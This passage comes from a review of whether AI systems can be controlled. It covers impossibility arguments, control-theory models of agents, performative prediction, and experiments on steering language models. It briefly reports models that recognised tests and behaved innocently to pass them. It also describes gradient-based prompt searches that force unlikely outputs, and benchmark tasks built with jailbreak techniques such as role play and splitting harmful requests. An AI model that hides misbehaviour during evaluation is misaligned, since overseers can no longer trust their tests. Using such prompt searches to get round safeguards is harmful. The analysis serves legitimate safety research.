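Yampolskiy also uses Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. He accepts that people could in theory avoid this limit by designing a particular AI to be safe, but doubts that they will. A leading machine learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%. If those researchers are ten times as productive as the others, the chance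 rises to about 9%, leaving about a 91% chance of what he calls an arbitrary AI. But workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build such a system. Developers who neglect safety also still choose their AI's architecture, its training and the tools it can use, so it is not arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy's estimate is about what developers are likely to do, so it cannot show that controlling a general AI is impossible.

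By his own account, the argument rules out perfect control, meaning safety and control "with 100% certainty". He regards anything less as insufficient when human extinction is at stake. People could reasonably share that judgement about acceptable risk, but it does not follow from the impossibility results. He also accepts that a system that gives up some capability for control could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

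### Landry and Ellen's argument from selection

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research, base their case on evolution. They belong to a small group of researchers who call their field Limits to Control. Remmelt Ellen, in *Limits to Control*, defines the main terms:

- **Control:** System A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the states that A wants. An AI that controls its own effects has to track them internally and correct them externally.
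- **Fully autonomous AI:** An assembly of artificial components that keeps learning new functions and maintaining itself without humans or other organic life.
- **Safety:** The surrounding conditions that the AI causes stay within the range in which humans can survive.
- **Long term:** In theory for ever, and in practice hundreds of years.

This is a minimal standard of safety, since an AI that kept everybody alive in cages would meet it. Landry and Ellen argue that a fully autonomous AI would eventually fail even this standard:

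1. Machines need conditions that people cannot survive. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and the chips run best in extreme cold.
2. Each component affects its surroundings in many ways. Components whose effects help them to last or to be copied become more common, even if no AI intends this.
3. To prevent a harmful drift, a controller must detect the effects, model them, simulate what they will lead to, compare the results with what it wants, and make corrections.
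4. The controller can do this for only a tiny share of the effects, whereas selection acts on all of them.

Substrate-needs convergence is the predicted drift of the environment towards the conditions machines need, until people can no longer live in it. Landry estimates that it would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Unlike the more familiar worry that an AI will seek resources to achieve its goals, this prediction does not depend on what the AI's goals are. Friendly values at the start would not prevent the drift, since selection could change those values too.

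Landry and Ellen draw a stronger conclusion than Alfonseca and Yampolskiy do, claiming that nobody can guarantee a reasonable upper limit on the chance of human extinction over the long term. If they are right, neither perfect control nor long-term probabilistic control is possible.

Premise 4 is the weak point, because a controller rarely has to track every interaction. Landry and Ellen argue that making the AI larger makes control harder, since interactions multiply faster than components. Going from 1,000 components to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. But a thermostat controls the temperature of a room containing about 10²⁷ air molecules by measuring a single number. Under the data-rate theorem, the minimum rate of information that a controller of a linear system needs depends only on the directions in which deviations grow. Human survival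 depends on conditions such as temperature, oxygen and the concentration of poisons, which instruments can measure without following each component.

The argument therefore also has to assume that either some lethal effects stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, or the AI stops making the corrections. Landry and Ellen argue for the second possibility. They say that safeguards that protect people use up resources and restrict what components can do, so components without them would spread faster. Ellen expects selection to remove such a safeguard, which he compares to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria.

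How fast this could happen depends on how much the copies vary, because selection cannot act on identical copies. In online discussions of the argument, one critic proposed that a well-designed AI could keep its successors almost identical to itself by using error-correcting codes, which detect and repair changes in stored data. Ellen replied that perfect copies of hardware are infeasible and that the system would continue to learn new code from its surroundings. His reply shows that variation would remain, but not that it would favour components that harm people, or that the AI could not remove such components.

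Another critic argued that intelligent beings can resist evolutionary pressure for a long time. Most Hindus in India have avoided eating cows for many generations, although the meat would be useful. A society of AIs might have a similar rule against polluting the Earth, backed by many redundant safeguards. If ten safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and failed independently, all ten would fail in the same year about once in ten billion years.

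Ellen answered that cows and people need much the same environment, and that a few thousand years is a short time in human evolution. Restraint among AIs would also have to be almost universal, because a small group that did not restrain itself could keep growing. He thinks redundancy suits machines such as aircraft, whose functions stay fixed, but would fail in a system that keeps changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed for. He is right that safeguards need to be independent, since ten safeguards that one change can disable are little better than one. But an AI could update its safeguards as it changes, and the argument does not settle the central question of whether it could do so fast enough.

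The critic also pointed out that success depends on the kind of mind and world involved. One can easily imagine a simple world where a controller manages all the relevant feedback, so Landry and Ellen need to identify what makes this impossible in the real one. Ellen again answered that evolution acts on more effects than any controller can track, which another reader found more asserted than proven. Ellen has also argued that the burden of proof should fall on people who say such an AI would be safe. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to build one, given the stakes, but it does not supply the missing steps of an impossibility proof. One defender of the argument has accepted that the relative strength of an AI's values and the forces acting against them is a crux that researchers still need to investigate.

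When the group looked for collaborators to help write a proof, it acknowledged that nobody had constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. Landry had set out his reasoning in computer programs and in an analytical language of his own, which other researchers could not readily check. Anders Sandberg, a researcher working with the group, suggested starting with a toy model that represents both the AI and the system meant to keep it aligned as functions on strings of bits. Each function has a complexity and a "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly it mixes its inputs. The problem is to determine when the alignment system can keep the AI's output within a desired set.

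In June 2025, members of the group met at the University of Louisville. According to Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, the programme included a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, with the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" It also listed two forthcoming papers, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. The first paper does not appear to have come out by December 2026. The forum page on the field, *Limits to Control*, lists later essays, including Ellen's *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* from July 2025.

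The data-rate theorem is an example of a useful answer to Sandberg's question. An engineer who knows a linear system's growth factor can use the theorem to calculate how much information the controller needs, then check whether the sensor supplies it. Landry and Ellen compare the effects a controller can track with the effects on which selection acts, but they have no way to measure either quantity, so nobody can use their argument to determine whether a particular AI design is past the limit or how long it would take to become dangerous.

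Their argument also does not rule out temporary control. Some safety researchers hope only to control AI systems for long enough to get important work out of them, including safety research. Doubts about that plan rest on evidence from actual systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which AIs recognised that they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. Such behaviour could make even temporary control unreliable, though not impossible, because developers may rely on misleading tests when deciding how much freedom to give an AI.

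## Models and simulations of AI systems inside feedback loops

Unlike impossibility arguments, which try to cover every possible AI, a mathematical model covers only the systems that fit its equations. For those systems, it can give numbers, such as how often an agent can change strategy before its errors start to grow. These numbers depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions, including where the controller ends and the system it controls begins.

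*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) shows how much that boundary matters. A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. The paper treats the harness as the controller and the model as an open-loop part inside it. It concludes that stability is a property of the harness and does not improve when developers upgrade the model. But in the single-copy example, deviations multiply by 1.2 − k at each step. If the harness returns an error message and the model decides how strongly to correct, the model sets k, so a better model can stabilise the loop. Without the error message, k is zero however good the model is. Stability therefore depends on both the harness and the model, and the paper's conclusion comes from attributing it to the harness alone.

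### Agents that change their own controller

Eslami and Yu model the whole agent in one set of equations and define agency as the authority to change four things while it runs: the controller's parameters θ, the choice of controller σ, the workflow c that connects the components, and the goal ζ. A thermostat is autonomous because it works without help, but it has no agency in this sense because it cannot change its own rule.

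| Level | What the agent can change | Nadia's assistant | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Always moves £100 when the balance is low | Fixed |
| 2 | Parameters and memory | Learns that £120 works better | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which prepared strategy or tool to use | Switches from "save first" to "bills first" | Switched |
| 4 | The workflow | Adds a forecasting step before each transfer | Hybrid, with jumps in structure |
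| 5 | The goal and the design | Replaces the savings target with paying off debt | Hybrid, with an evolving design |

Each level includes the powers of those below it. All these quantities affect what happens next, so they belong in the state, which becomes

ξ = (x, θ, σ, c, ζ, m)

where x describes Nadia's finances and m is the assistant's memory. Her messages enter as outside inputs. Nothing in the equations makes what she writes depend on what the assistant has done, so they leave out the loop between the person and the AI.

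### Stable parts, unstable whole

Two controllers can each be stable even though switching between them is not. Suppose an assistant tracks two errors, a and b, and has two rules for correcting them:

Rule 1: next a = 0.5a + 2b, next b = 0.5b

Rule 2: next a = 0.5a, next b = 2a + 0.5b

Under either rule alone, both errors die out, although one may rise first. If the errors start at a = 0 and b = 1 and the assistant alternates the rules at every step, (a, b) goes to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). The errors grow about 4.5-fold every two steps because each switch comes when the temporary rise is near its peak. If the assistant keeps each rule for five steps before switching, the errors shrink.

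Eslami and Yu's stability condition limits how often a system can switch between controllers. A Lyapunov function V measures the size of the deviation. Between switches, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). Each controller has its own V, so a switch can multiply the measured deviation by up to ν. If switches come τ seconds apart on average, V shrinks overall when νe^(−γτ) < 1, which means τ > ln ν/γ.

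Adaptation and delay both slow the decay. Parameters that change at a rate of up to ρ reduce γ by Lρ, where L is the sensitivity of V to those changes. A total delay of D seconds, including the time for reasoning and calling tools, reduces it by βD. The condition becomes

γ > Lρ + βD + ln ν/τ

Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. The full version has two more terms, for changes to the workflow and to the goal. With the values they use in their simulations (γ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2), an adaptation rate of 0.4 adds 0.32 to the total, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.25, and a switch every three seconds adds 0.26. Any two of these add up to less than γ, but all three add up to 0.83. A team that tested the features in pairs could approve every pair and still lose the stability guarantee when all three are combined. If separate agents handle the learning, the tools and the goals,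 none of them can check the condition alone.

Hysteresis is one way to space switches out in time, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the score that triggers a switch has to move from −h to h and changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches.

The theorem behind the full budget has contradictory requirements unless the frozen parameters and goal are zero. It requires V to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole reduced state, including the parameters and the goal, but also requires V to shrink towards zero while the parameters and the goal stay frozen. The contradiction disappears if V measures only the finances and the memory, but the guarantee then no longer covers where the goal ends up.

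### What the simulations tested

Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two numbers in its state:

rate of change of x(t) = A_σ x(t) + A_d x(t − D)

The agent switches between two matrices, A₁ = [−3.89, −3.27; 1.54, 0.72] and A₂ = [−3.12, 0.48; −5.50, 0.45], each of which is stable alone (semicolons separate rows). The delayed term uses A_d = [0, 0; 0.8, 0.2]. The combined test has two runs.

| | Run that settled | Run that diverged |
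|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate ρ | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| Time between switches τ | 4.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Delay D | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Budget left from 0.609 | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The two runs differ in all three settings, so they cannot establish Eslami and Yu's conclusion that the sign of the remaining budget is a reliable early warning of instability. The stability condition is also only sufficient, so a negative budget removes the guarantee of stability but does not imply divergence. Adaptation uses the most budget in the second run, but it cannot have made x diverge because θ does not appear in the printed equation for x. Even without adaptation's share, the second run is 1.86 over budget.

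A separate test varied the switching time and the delay. With no delay or adaptation, the theory predicts a threshold of 0.788/0.609, or 1.30 seconds between switches. Eslami and Yu report the observed boundary as 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another, and present both as agreeing with the theory. The match is weaker than it looks because the calculation uses 0.609, the slowest decay rate of A₂ alone. The A_d term acts even when the delay is zero, and the slowest decay rate of A₂ + A_d is only about 0.10. With that rate and the same ν, the threshold would be nearly 8 seconds.

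The simulations support the qualitative point. Longer delays required longer gaps between switches, and in another test, frequent switching between two stable control architectures made the system unstable. Nobody has estimated L, β or ν for a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounding such quantities may be difficult, and set the ambiguity of human language to zero.

### Perrier's stack and toy model

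Perrier's Alignment Control Stack divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, each with its own measurements and control inputs.

| Layer | Example of a measurement | Example of a control input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Power use | Processor speed |
| 2. System software | Memory use | Limits on what a program can access |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | A cap on each update |
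| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Choice of layers |
| 5. Training process | Error during training | Data and objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity score | Output filter |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Effect of disabling a component | Edits to weights |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings | Reward model |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Rate of cooperation | Incentives |
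| 10. Societal impact | Reported incidents | Laws and audits |

Perrier wants the controller at each layer to guarantee limits on its behaviour, so that the layer above can treat it as a well-understood controlled system. That would help a developer see, for instance, whether a change in training undermines an output filter. But not every layer depends on the one below it. Interpretability is a set of methods for examining the architecture and the training, and a reward model can run without it, so the stack is more useful as a checklist of places to intervene than as a ready-made cascade of controllers.

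His toy model with a single safety score connects layers 5 and 6. Training subtracts an update u from the weights w, and the score is cᵀw plus noise. The controller is designed to keep the score near a target while keeping the weights and updates small. Because the equations are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the separation principle applies, so an engineer can design the best estimator of the weights and the best controller separately, and the combination is optimal.

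The printed control law has no term for the target, however. With one weight, no noise and equal penalties on weight and update, it multiplies the weight by about 0.38 at each step. The score goes to zero even if the target is 1. An added constant would fix this, but the assumptions themselves leave out much of what makes AI hard to control:

- **Prompts.** The expected score depends only on the weights, so a polite question and an attempt to break the safeguards get the same one. Perrier's own general description of layer 6 makes behaviour depend on the input.
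- **Interactions.** An update changes the score by −cᵀu whatever the network has already learned. Two updates that leave the score unchanged separately can never change it together.
- **Rare failures.** Suppose a model's harm score is 100 on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1. A Gaussian with those values would put the chance of a score above 10 at less than one in 10²².

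The model also unrealistically assumes that the controller knows c and has to estimate the weights, when real developers can read every weight from a file but do not know c.

Perrier also responds to the objection that AI is too complex for formal control. He argues that approximate or layered models can still give useful safety bounds, and that engineers already use control theory on robot swarms and complex networks. He answers the objection that control would take too much computation by proposing model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead and then replans. He argues that the goal is principled and robust performance, and that perfect optimality is unnecessary. This is a good answer about computing power, but it does not supply the missing model, which a controller needs to predict the effects of its inputs even one step ahead.

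### Predictions that change what they predict

Perrier's toy model does not include users. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the population they describe. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on new data, which closes a feedback loop.

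Suppose an assistant predicts how much its users will spend on eating out each week, in tens of pounds, and hearing the prediction θ influences what they spend. Their average spending is μ + εθ. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average itself, so retraining on the latest data gives

θ(next) = μ + εθ

The table starts from θ = 0 with μ = 1. The last column adds a penalty on large predictions.

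| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.2 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 | 2.98 |
| Eventually | 2 | Grows without limit | 3.33 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 2. With ε = 1.2, the same formula gives −5, but the prediction's distance from that point grows by a fifth each round, as deviations did in the single-copy example. Each new model fits its training data on average, but its error once people react to it is larger than its predecessor's.

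Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Retraining converges if ε is smaller than the ratio of the loss function's minimum curvature to the maximum rate at which its slope changes. For squared error, this ratio is 1. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, if drivers all avoid a road when an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and all take it otherwise, the retrained forecast alternates forever between 100% and 0%.

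Retraining can settle on a model that is not the most accurate one available. In another of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ or ½ − μ − εθ, depending on a visible feature, and the model predicts ½ + θ or ½ − θ. If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, with an average squared error of 0.1875. The lowest possible error is 0.1833, at θ = 0.33. The error is lower there because the model's predictions make the coin more biased, and so easier to predict. A company that optimised an assistant for predicting its users would have a similar incentive to make them predictable, whether or not that was good for them. Retraining alone would not reveal the more accurate model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares a stable point, where retraining has settled, to an echo chamber, because the data collected at that point never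 contradict the model.

### Memory, strong feedback and inherited errors

The original theory assumes that people react fully before the next round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later versions in which the population has a memory. In one of them, only some people respond to each new model. If half respond, the multiplier in the spending example changes from ε to 0.5 + 0.5ε. For ε = 1.2 this is 1.1, so the prediction still runs away, but more slowly. If people react against the prediction, with ε = −1.2, the multiplier is −0.1 and the loop settles quickly, whereas it would diverge if everybody responded at once. Slow reactions therefore help against overcorrection but cannot stop a self-fulfilling prediction from running away. Developers can also add memory by including data from earlier rounds when they retrain. *Tight Lower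 Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this converges for a broader class of problems.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even under strong feedback. A penalty of size δ on large predictions changes the rule to θ(next) = (μ + εθ)/(1 + δ), which converges for positive ε if δ > ε − 1. With δ = 0.5, as in the last column of the table, the prediction settles at 3.33, but people who hear it spend 5, so the model is stable but permanently wrong. Hardt claims that the model still ranks options correctly, such as which of two videos is better, even though the predicted amounts are wrong. This holds when the feedback is equally strong for every option.

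Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If 90% of each round's data is synthetic and 10% is real, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round and is below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. If developers keep all the old data and add the same mixture each time, halving the gap eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 1,000. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes, whereas Hardt cites earlier work in which such models degenerated. With finite samples, rare kinds of text can drop out by chance, which his equations don't model.

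*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does account for sampling error. An error in one round changes the data for the next, so uncertainty accumulates. If each round of the spending example adds an independent error with variance s², the total variance approaches s²/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.9 this is more than five times s², so a 95% interval calculated from s² alone contains the true stable value only about 61% of the time. Intervals also contained the true value much less often than intended in the paper's experiments, which included a system that learns which language model responses to sample. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a worse case, in which existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

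### From simulations to a general-purpose AI

Even a toy simulation can show that switching between stable controllers is not always stable, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Showing that a particular AI is stable requires measuring the constants. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population's data change across different deployed models. Most experiments combine real data with an assumed reaction. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records and assumed that each applicant would shift the adjustable features by −εθ. Because they set the strength of the feedback themselves, the simulation could not measure how strongly actual borrowers respond.

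A general-purpose AI also influences people on many subjects at once. For example, its predictions about spending and about saving might each feed back on themselves with strength 0.5 and on each other with strength 0.6. Each loop settles when tested alone, but when both run together, an error that affects both equally grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round.

A developer could use Hardt's method for measuring feedback to find such effects. In the unpenalised run with ε = 1.2, the first three predictions are 0, 1 and 2.2. The ratio of the successive changes, 1.2/1, is ε, so the developer could detect the instability after two rounds of retraining. With many linked quantities, the developer needs about as many independent changes as there are quantities. For 1,000 quantities, this would take roughly 1,000 informative rounds, and people would have to keep responding in the same way throughout.

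## Experiments on how far language models can be steered

Researchers can measure which outputs a given set of inputs can produce, even without the constants that a stability analysis needs. Since 2023 they have tried this with prompts, corrections to a network's activations, and commands to stop. Each group defines "controllable" differently, so a model can pass one group's test and fail another's.

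### Steering towards a meaning

In early 2023 a company restricted access to a popular chatbot after users steered it into disturbing conversations. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could use prompts to bring such a bot to any state they chose.

Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so the target is a meaning instead of an exact text. A function φ sorts complete sentences into classes, each representing one meaning. "The rent is due on the 1st" and "You pay your landlord on the first of the month" have the same meaning if φ puts them in the same class. People have to supply φ, for example by labelling or ranking sentences, and different people may sort the same sentences differently.

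Soatto and colleagues defined controllability as almost certain reachability, and derived conditions under which a well-trained bot has this property for every meaning. Requiring only that a meaning be reachable with some probability would be too weak, because a model that samples its words gives every token a probability above zero, so any sentence can turn up by chance. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of one in a million, the sentence turns up on average once in 10¹²⁰ attempts.

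They deduced their result from assumptions about how well the model has learned, and tested those assumptions only in limited experiments. The result also assumes that the controller has as much time and memory as it needs, so Nadia cannot use it to predict whether her next message will work.

### Searching for short prompts

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) limited the length of the prompt and reduced the target to a single token. In each test case, the controller puts a prompt in front of a fixed passage from Wikipedia and succeeds if the target becomes the model's most likely next token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of test cases if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens succeeds.

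The experiments used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023. A program used a simple greedy search to look for prompts of one to three tokens. If that failed, it tried prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens using greedy coordinate gradient, a stronger method that uses the network's gradients to find promising token swaps.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
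| The token that really came next in the passage | Over 97% in all three models |
| Each of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | At least 85% in all three models |
| Tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from likeliest to least likely | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The first test used 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the second used 25 passages. In the third test, the search reached some unlikely tokens with prompts about as short as those needed for likely tokens. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A developer therefore cannot rule out an output just because the model normally gives it a very low probability.

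All these shares are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only the next token, so a prompt that makes "transfer" the next word may not make the model write a sensible plan for a transfer.

### A limit on what a prompt can do

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. At each position i, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. Take the output that the passage produces without any prompt, and let pᵢ be the size of the part that is perpendicular to the desired output. A prompt of k tokens cannot produce the desired output if, at any position,

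pᵢ > kγᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α σᵥMᵤ / gᵢ and α = σ_q σ_key MᵤMₓ / √d_key

Mᵤ is the greatest length of any prompt token's vector, and Mₓ is the same for the passage's tokens. The three σ's are the largest factors by which the layer's value, query and key matrices can stretch a vector, and d_key is the dimension of the key vectors. gᵢ is the total weight that position i gives to the passage before the layer scales the weights to sum to one.

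The proof compares the unwanted part of the passage's contribution, which the prompt has to cancel and which has size gᵢpᵢ, with the most the prompt can cancel. One prompt token has a weight of at most e^α and contributes a vector of length at most σᵥMᵤ, so k tokens can cancel at most k·e^α·σᵥMᵤ. Scaling the weights divides both quantities by the same number, so it does not affect the comparison.

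Suppose the passage has a total weight of 50 and an unwanted part of size 3, so the prompt must cancel 150. If each prompt token has a weight of at most 5 and a vector of length at most 2, each token can cancel at most 10, so no prompt of 14 tokens or fewer can work. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so 15 tokens may not be enough.

The bound can be very loose because α is in an exponent. If α is 10, the formula allows each prompt token a weight of about 22,000. The bound also covers only one layer. A real model has dozens, with other components in between, so the theorem cannot show which of the targets the search missed were unreachable.

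### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) samples whole dialogues and records their outcomes, instead of using a program to search through meaningless strings, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. It treats the model as a black box, so the method works for any model whose output can be scored on a bounded scale.

The method divides the scale into Q cells. From one opening of a conversation, it runs J dialogues with randomly chosen inputs, where

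J = max(Q, log(δ/Q) / log(1 − ε))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then visits every cell that these inputs reach with probability ε or more. A single dialogue misses a given one of these cells with probability at most 1 − ε, and all J dialogues miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴶ. The probability of missing at least one of up to Q cells is therefore at most Q(1 − ε)ᴶ. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for J gives the second term. The first term is there because J dialogues cannot visit more than J cells.

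With 10 cells and δ = ε = 0.05, the second term is log(0.005)/log(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on Gemma3-4B. They approximated the true distribution with 10,000 responses, repeated the estimate 200 times, and found that about 40 samples were enough in practice.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a toxicity test with 8 cells, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. They call for 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. They seem to have mixed logarithms of two different bases. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a cell is 88% instead of 5%, so the intended guarantee no longer holds.

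The method also samples conversation openings to estimate which cells a user can reach from at least 90% of them. If the permitted 5% chance of error is split evenly between the two stages, the method's formulas call for 64 openings and 198 dialogues from each, or 12,672 dialogues in total.

However, the procedure keeps only the cells reached from every sampled opening, which is stricter than the 90% definition. Suppose 92% of openings can reach a cell and the rest cannot. The cell belongs in the set, but it has only about a 0.5% chance of being kept after 64 openings are sampled. Cheng and colleagues are therefore wrong that their estimate always contains the whole controllable set, and a gap in it may come from a few openings that cannot reach the missing cell. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that avoids this problem by keeping a cell if it is reached from at least 90% of the sampled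 openings.

### What the dialogues showed

In the main experiment, three small models from 2025 had to write a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. Another language model supplied unrelated conversation openings, and a trained classifier scored each story's formality. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message giving the score, the target, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each dialogue had up to five turns.

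When the first request contained no examples, none of the models was fully controllable, and Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range after five turns. When the request contained five example stories at different levels, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

Feedback often made the models overshoot, even though the messages contained the exact error. Some dialogues did converge. When asked for a formality of 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, its first four answers scored between 99.62% and 99.72%, and its fifth was identical to its second. The corrections had stopped helping, although these scores were within the experiment's tolerance of 10 points.

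Success on one task did not predict success on another. The table shows how much of the range each model covered when the request contained examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number, as requested | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete |

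SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it did not count as controllable because it was too sensitive to how the conversation began. A model can have a high average score even if steering fails from some openings.

Full coverage can also be misleading, because a model that can produce every output may still respond poorly to requests for a particular one. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call the missing property calibration. Without it, a controller knows that some input will produce the desired output, but not which input.

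In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range. Calibration also improved with size, mostly among the smallest models, and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well those systems follow such requests.

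### Why sampling and search can disagree

Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate the result when they describe the rest of Gemma3-4B's formality range as provably unreachable by any permitted sequence of prompts. The guarantee covers only results that the sampled inputs produce with a probability of at least ε, and in this experiment the wording followed fixed templates in which only the requested number varied. Cheng and colleagues had themselves checked by hand that prompts could produce stories at both ends of the scale.

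A deliberate search can find inputs that random sampling would almost always miss. If one prompt in a million produces a certain output, 104 random prompts have about a 0.01% chance of finding it. Lowering ε to one in a million would raise the required sample to about 5.3 million prompts. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts. Bhargava and colleagues' program found rare prompts among these because it followed the network's gradients.

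A search for prompts can show that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't show that it is unreachable, because the program may have missed a prompt that works. A successful search also doesn't show that people would ever type the prompt it found.

The right method therefore depends on who the controller is. Sampling realistic messages estimates what Nadia can get her assistant to do. A determined search is more relevant for an attacker with a computer and plenty of time, and finding no problems in 104 ordinary dialogues offers little reassurance against such an attacker.

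### Correcting the activations

According to Nosrati and colleagues, a language model can be steered by editing its parameters or intervening on its activations, as well as by changing its prompts. *LiSeCo* (2024) developed the form of activation feedback that makes the smallest correction needed to keep a measured property, such as toxicity, within a permitted range.

Suppose the reading of negative sentiment, Wᵀh + b, is 0.9, the upper limit is 0.5, and the squared length of W is 4. The correction to the activations h is

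u = (0.5 − 0.9) × W/4 = −0.1W

This changes the reading by −0.1 × 4 = −0.4, which brings it to 0.5. No smaller correction would reach 0.5, because any part of a change to h that is perpendicular to W makes the change larger without affecting the reading. If the reading is below the band, the same formula with the lower limit raises it, and if the reading is inside the band, the controller makes no change.

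Many other steering methods add the same vector every time. A fixed correction of −0.1W would also lower a harmless reading of 0.3 to −0.1, altering text that needed no correction. Activation feedback avoids this by taking the reading before applying any correction.

According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, the method made the output of the 2024 model Llama-3-8B less negative on a sentiment benchmark without making the text less natural. In a simulator, a similar controller slowed a robot without reducing its success at its tasks. These results are encouraging, but a correction could do other damage, such as making a model less accurate even though it still writes fluently.

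The mathematical guarantee covers the activations. *LiSeCo* gives conditions under which it would extend to the text, but describes the necessary assumptions as rigid. For example, if the sensor has learned to recognise insults and the model expresses contempt politely, the reading can stay in its band while the text is negative. The controller also treats each layer separately, so it may make a large correction in an early layer when a smaller one in a later layer would have been enough.

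### Whether agents yield to a stop signal

So far, the question has been whether a controller can obtain a chosen output. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) instead ask whether an AI agent yields to authority while it is working. They define a controllable agent as one that an explicit signal can stop, override, redirect or restrict, and that remains useful when there is no such signal.

Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories of security risk. Every task combines an objective, a safety or control condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. The team generated candidate tasks with several techniques for tricking models, such as role play and splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. A language model filtered the candidates, and people revised them and made the final selection.

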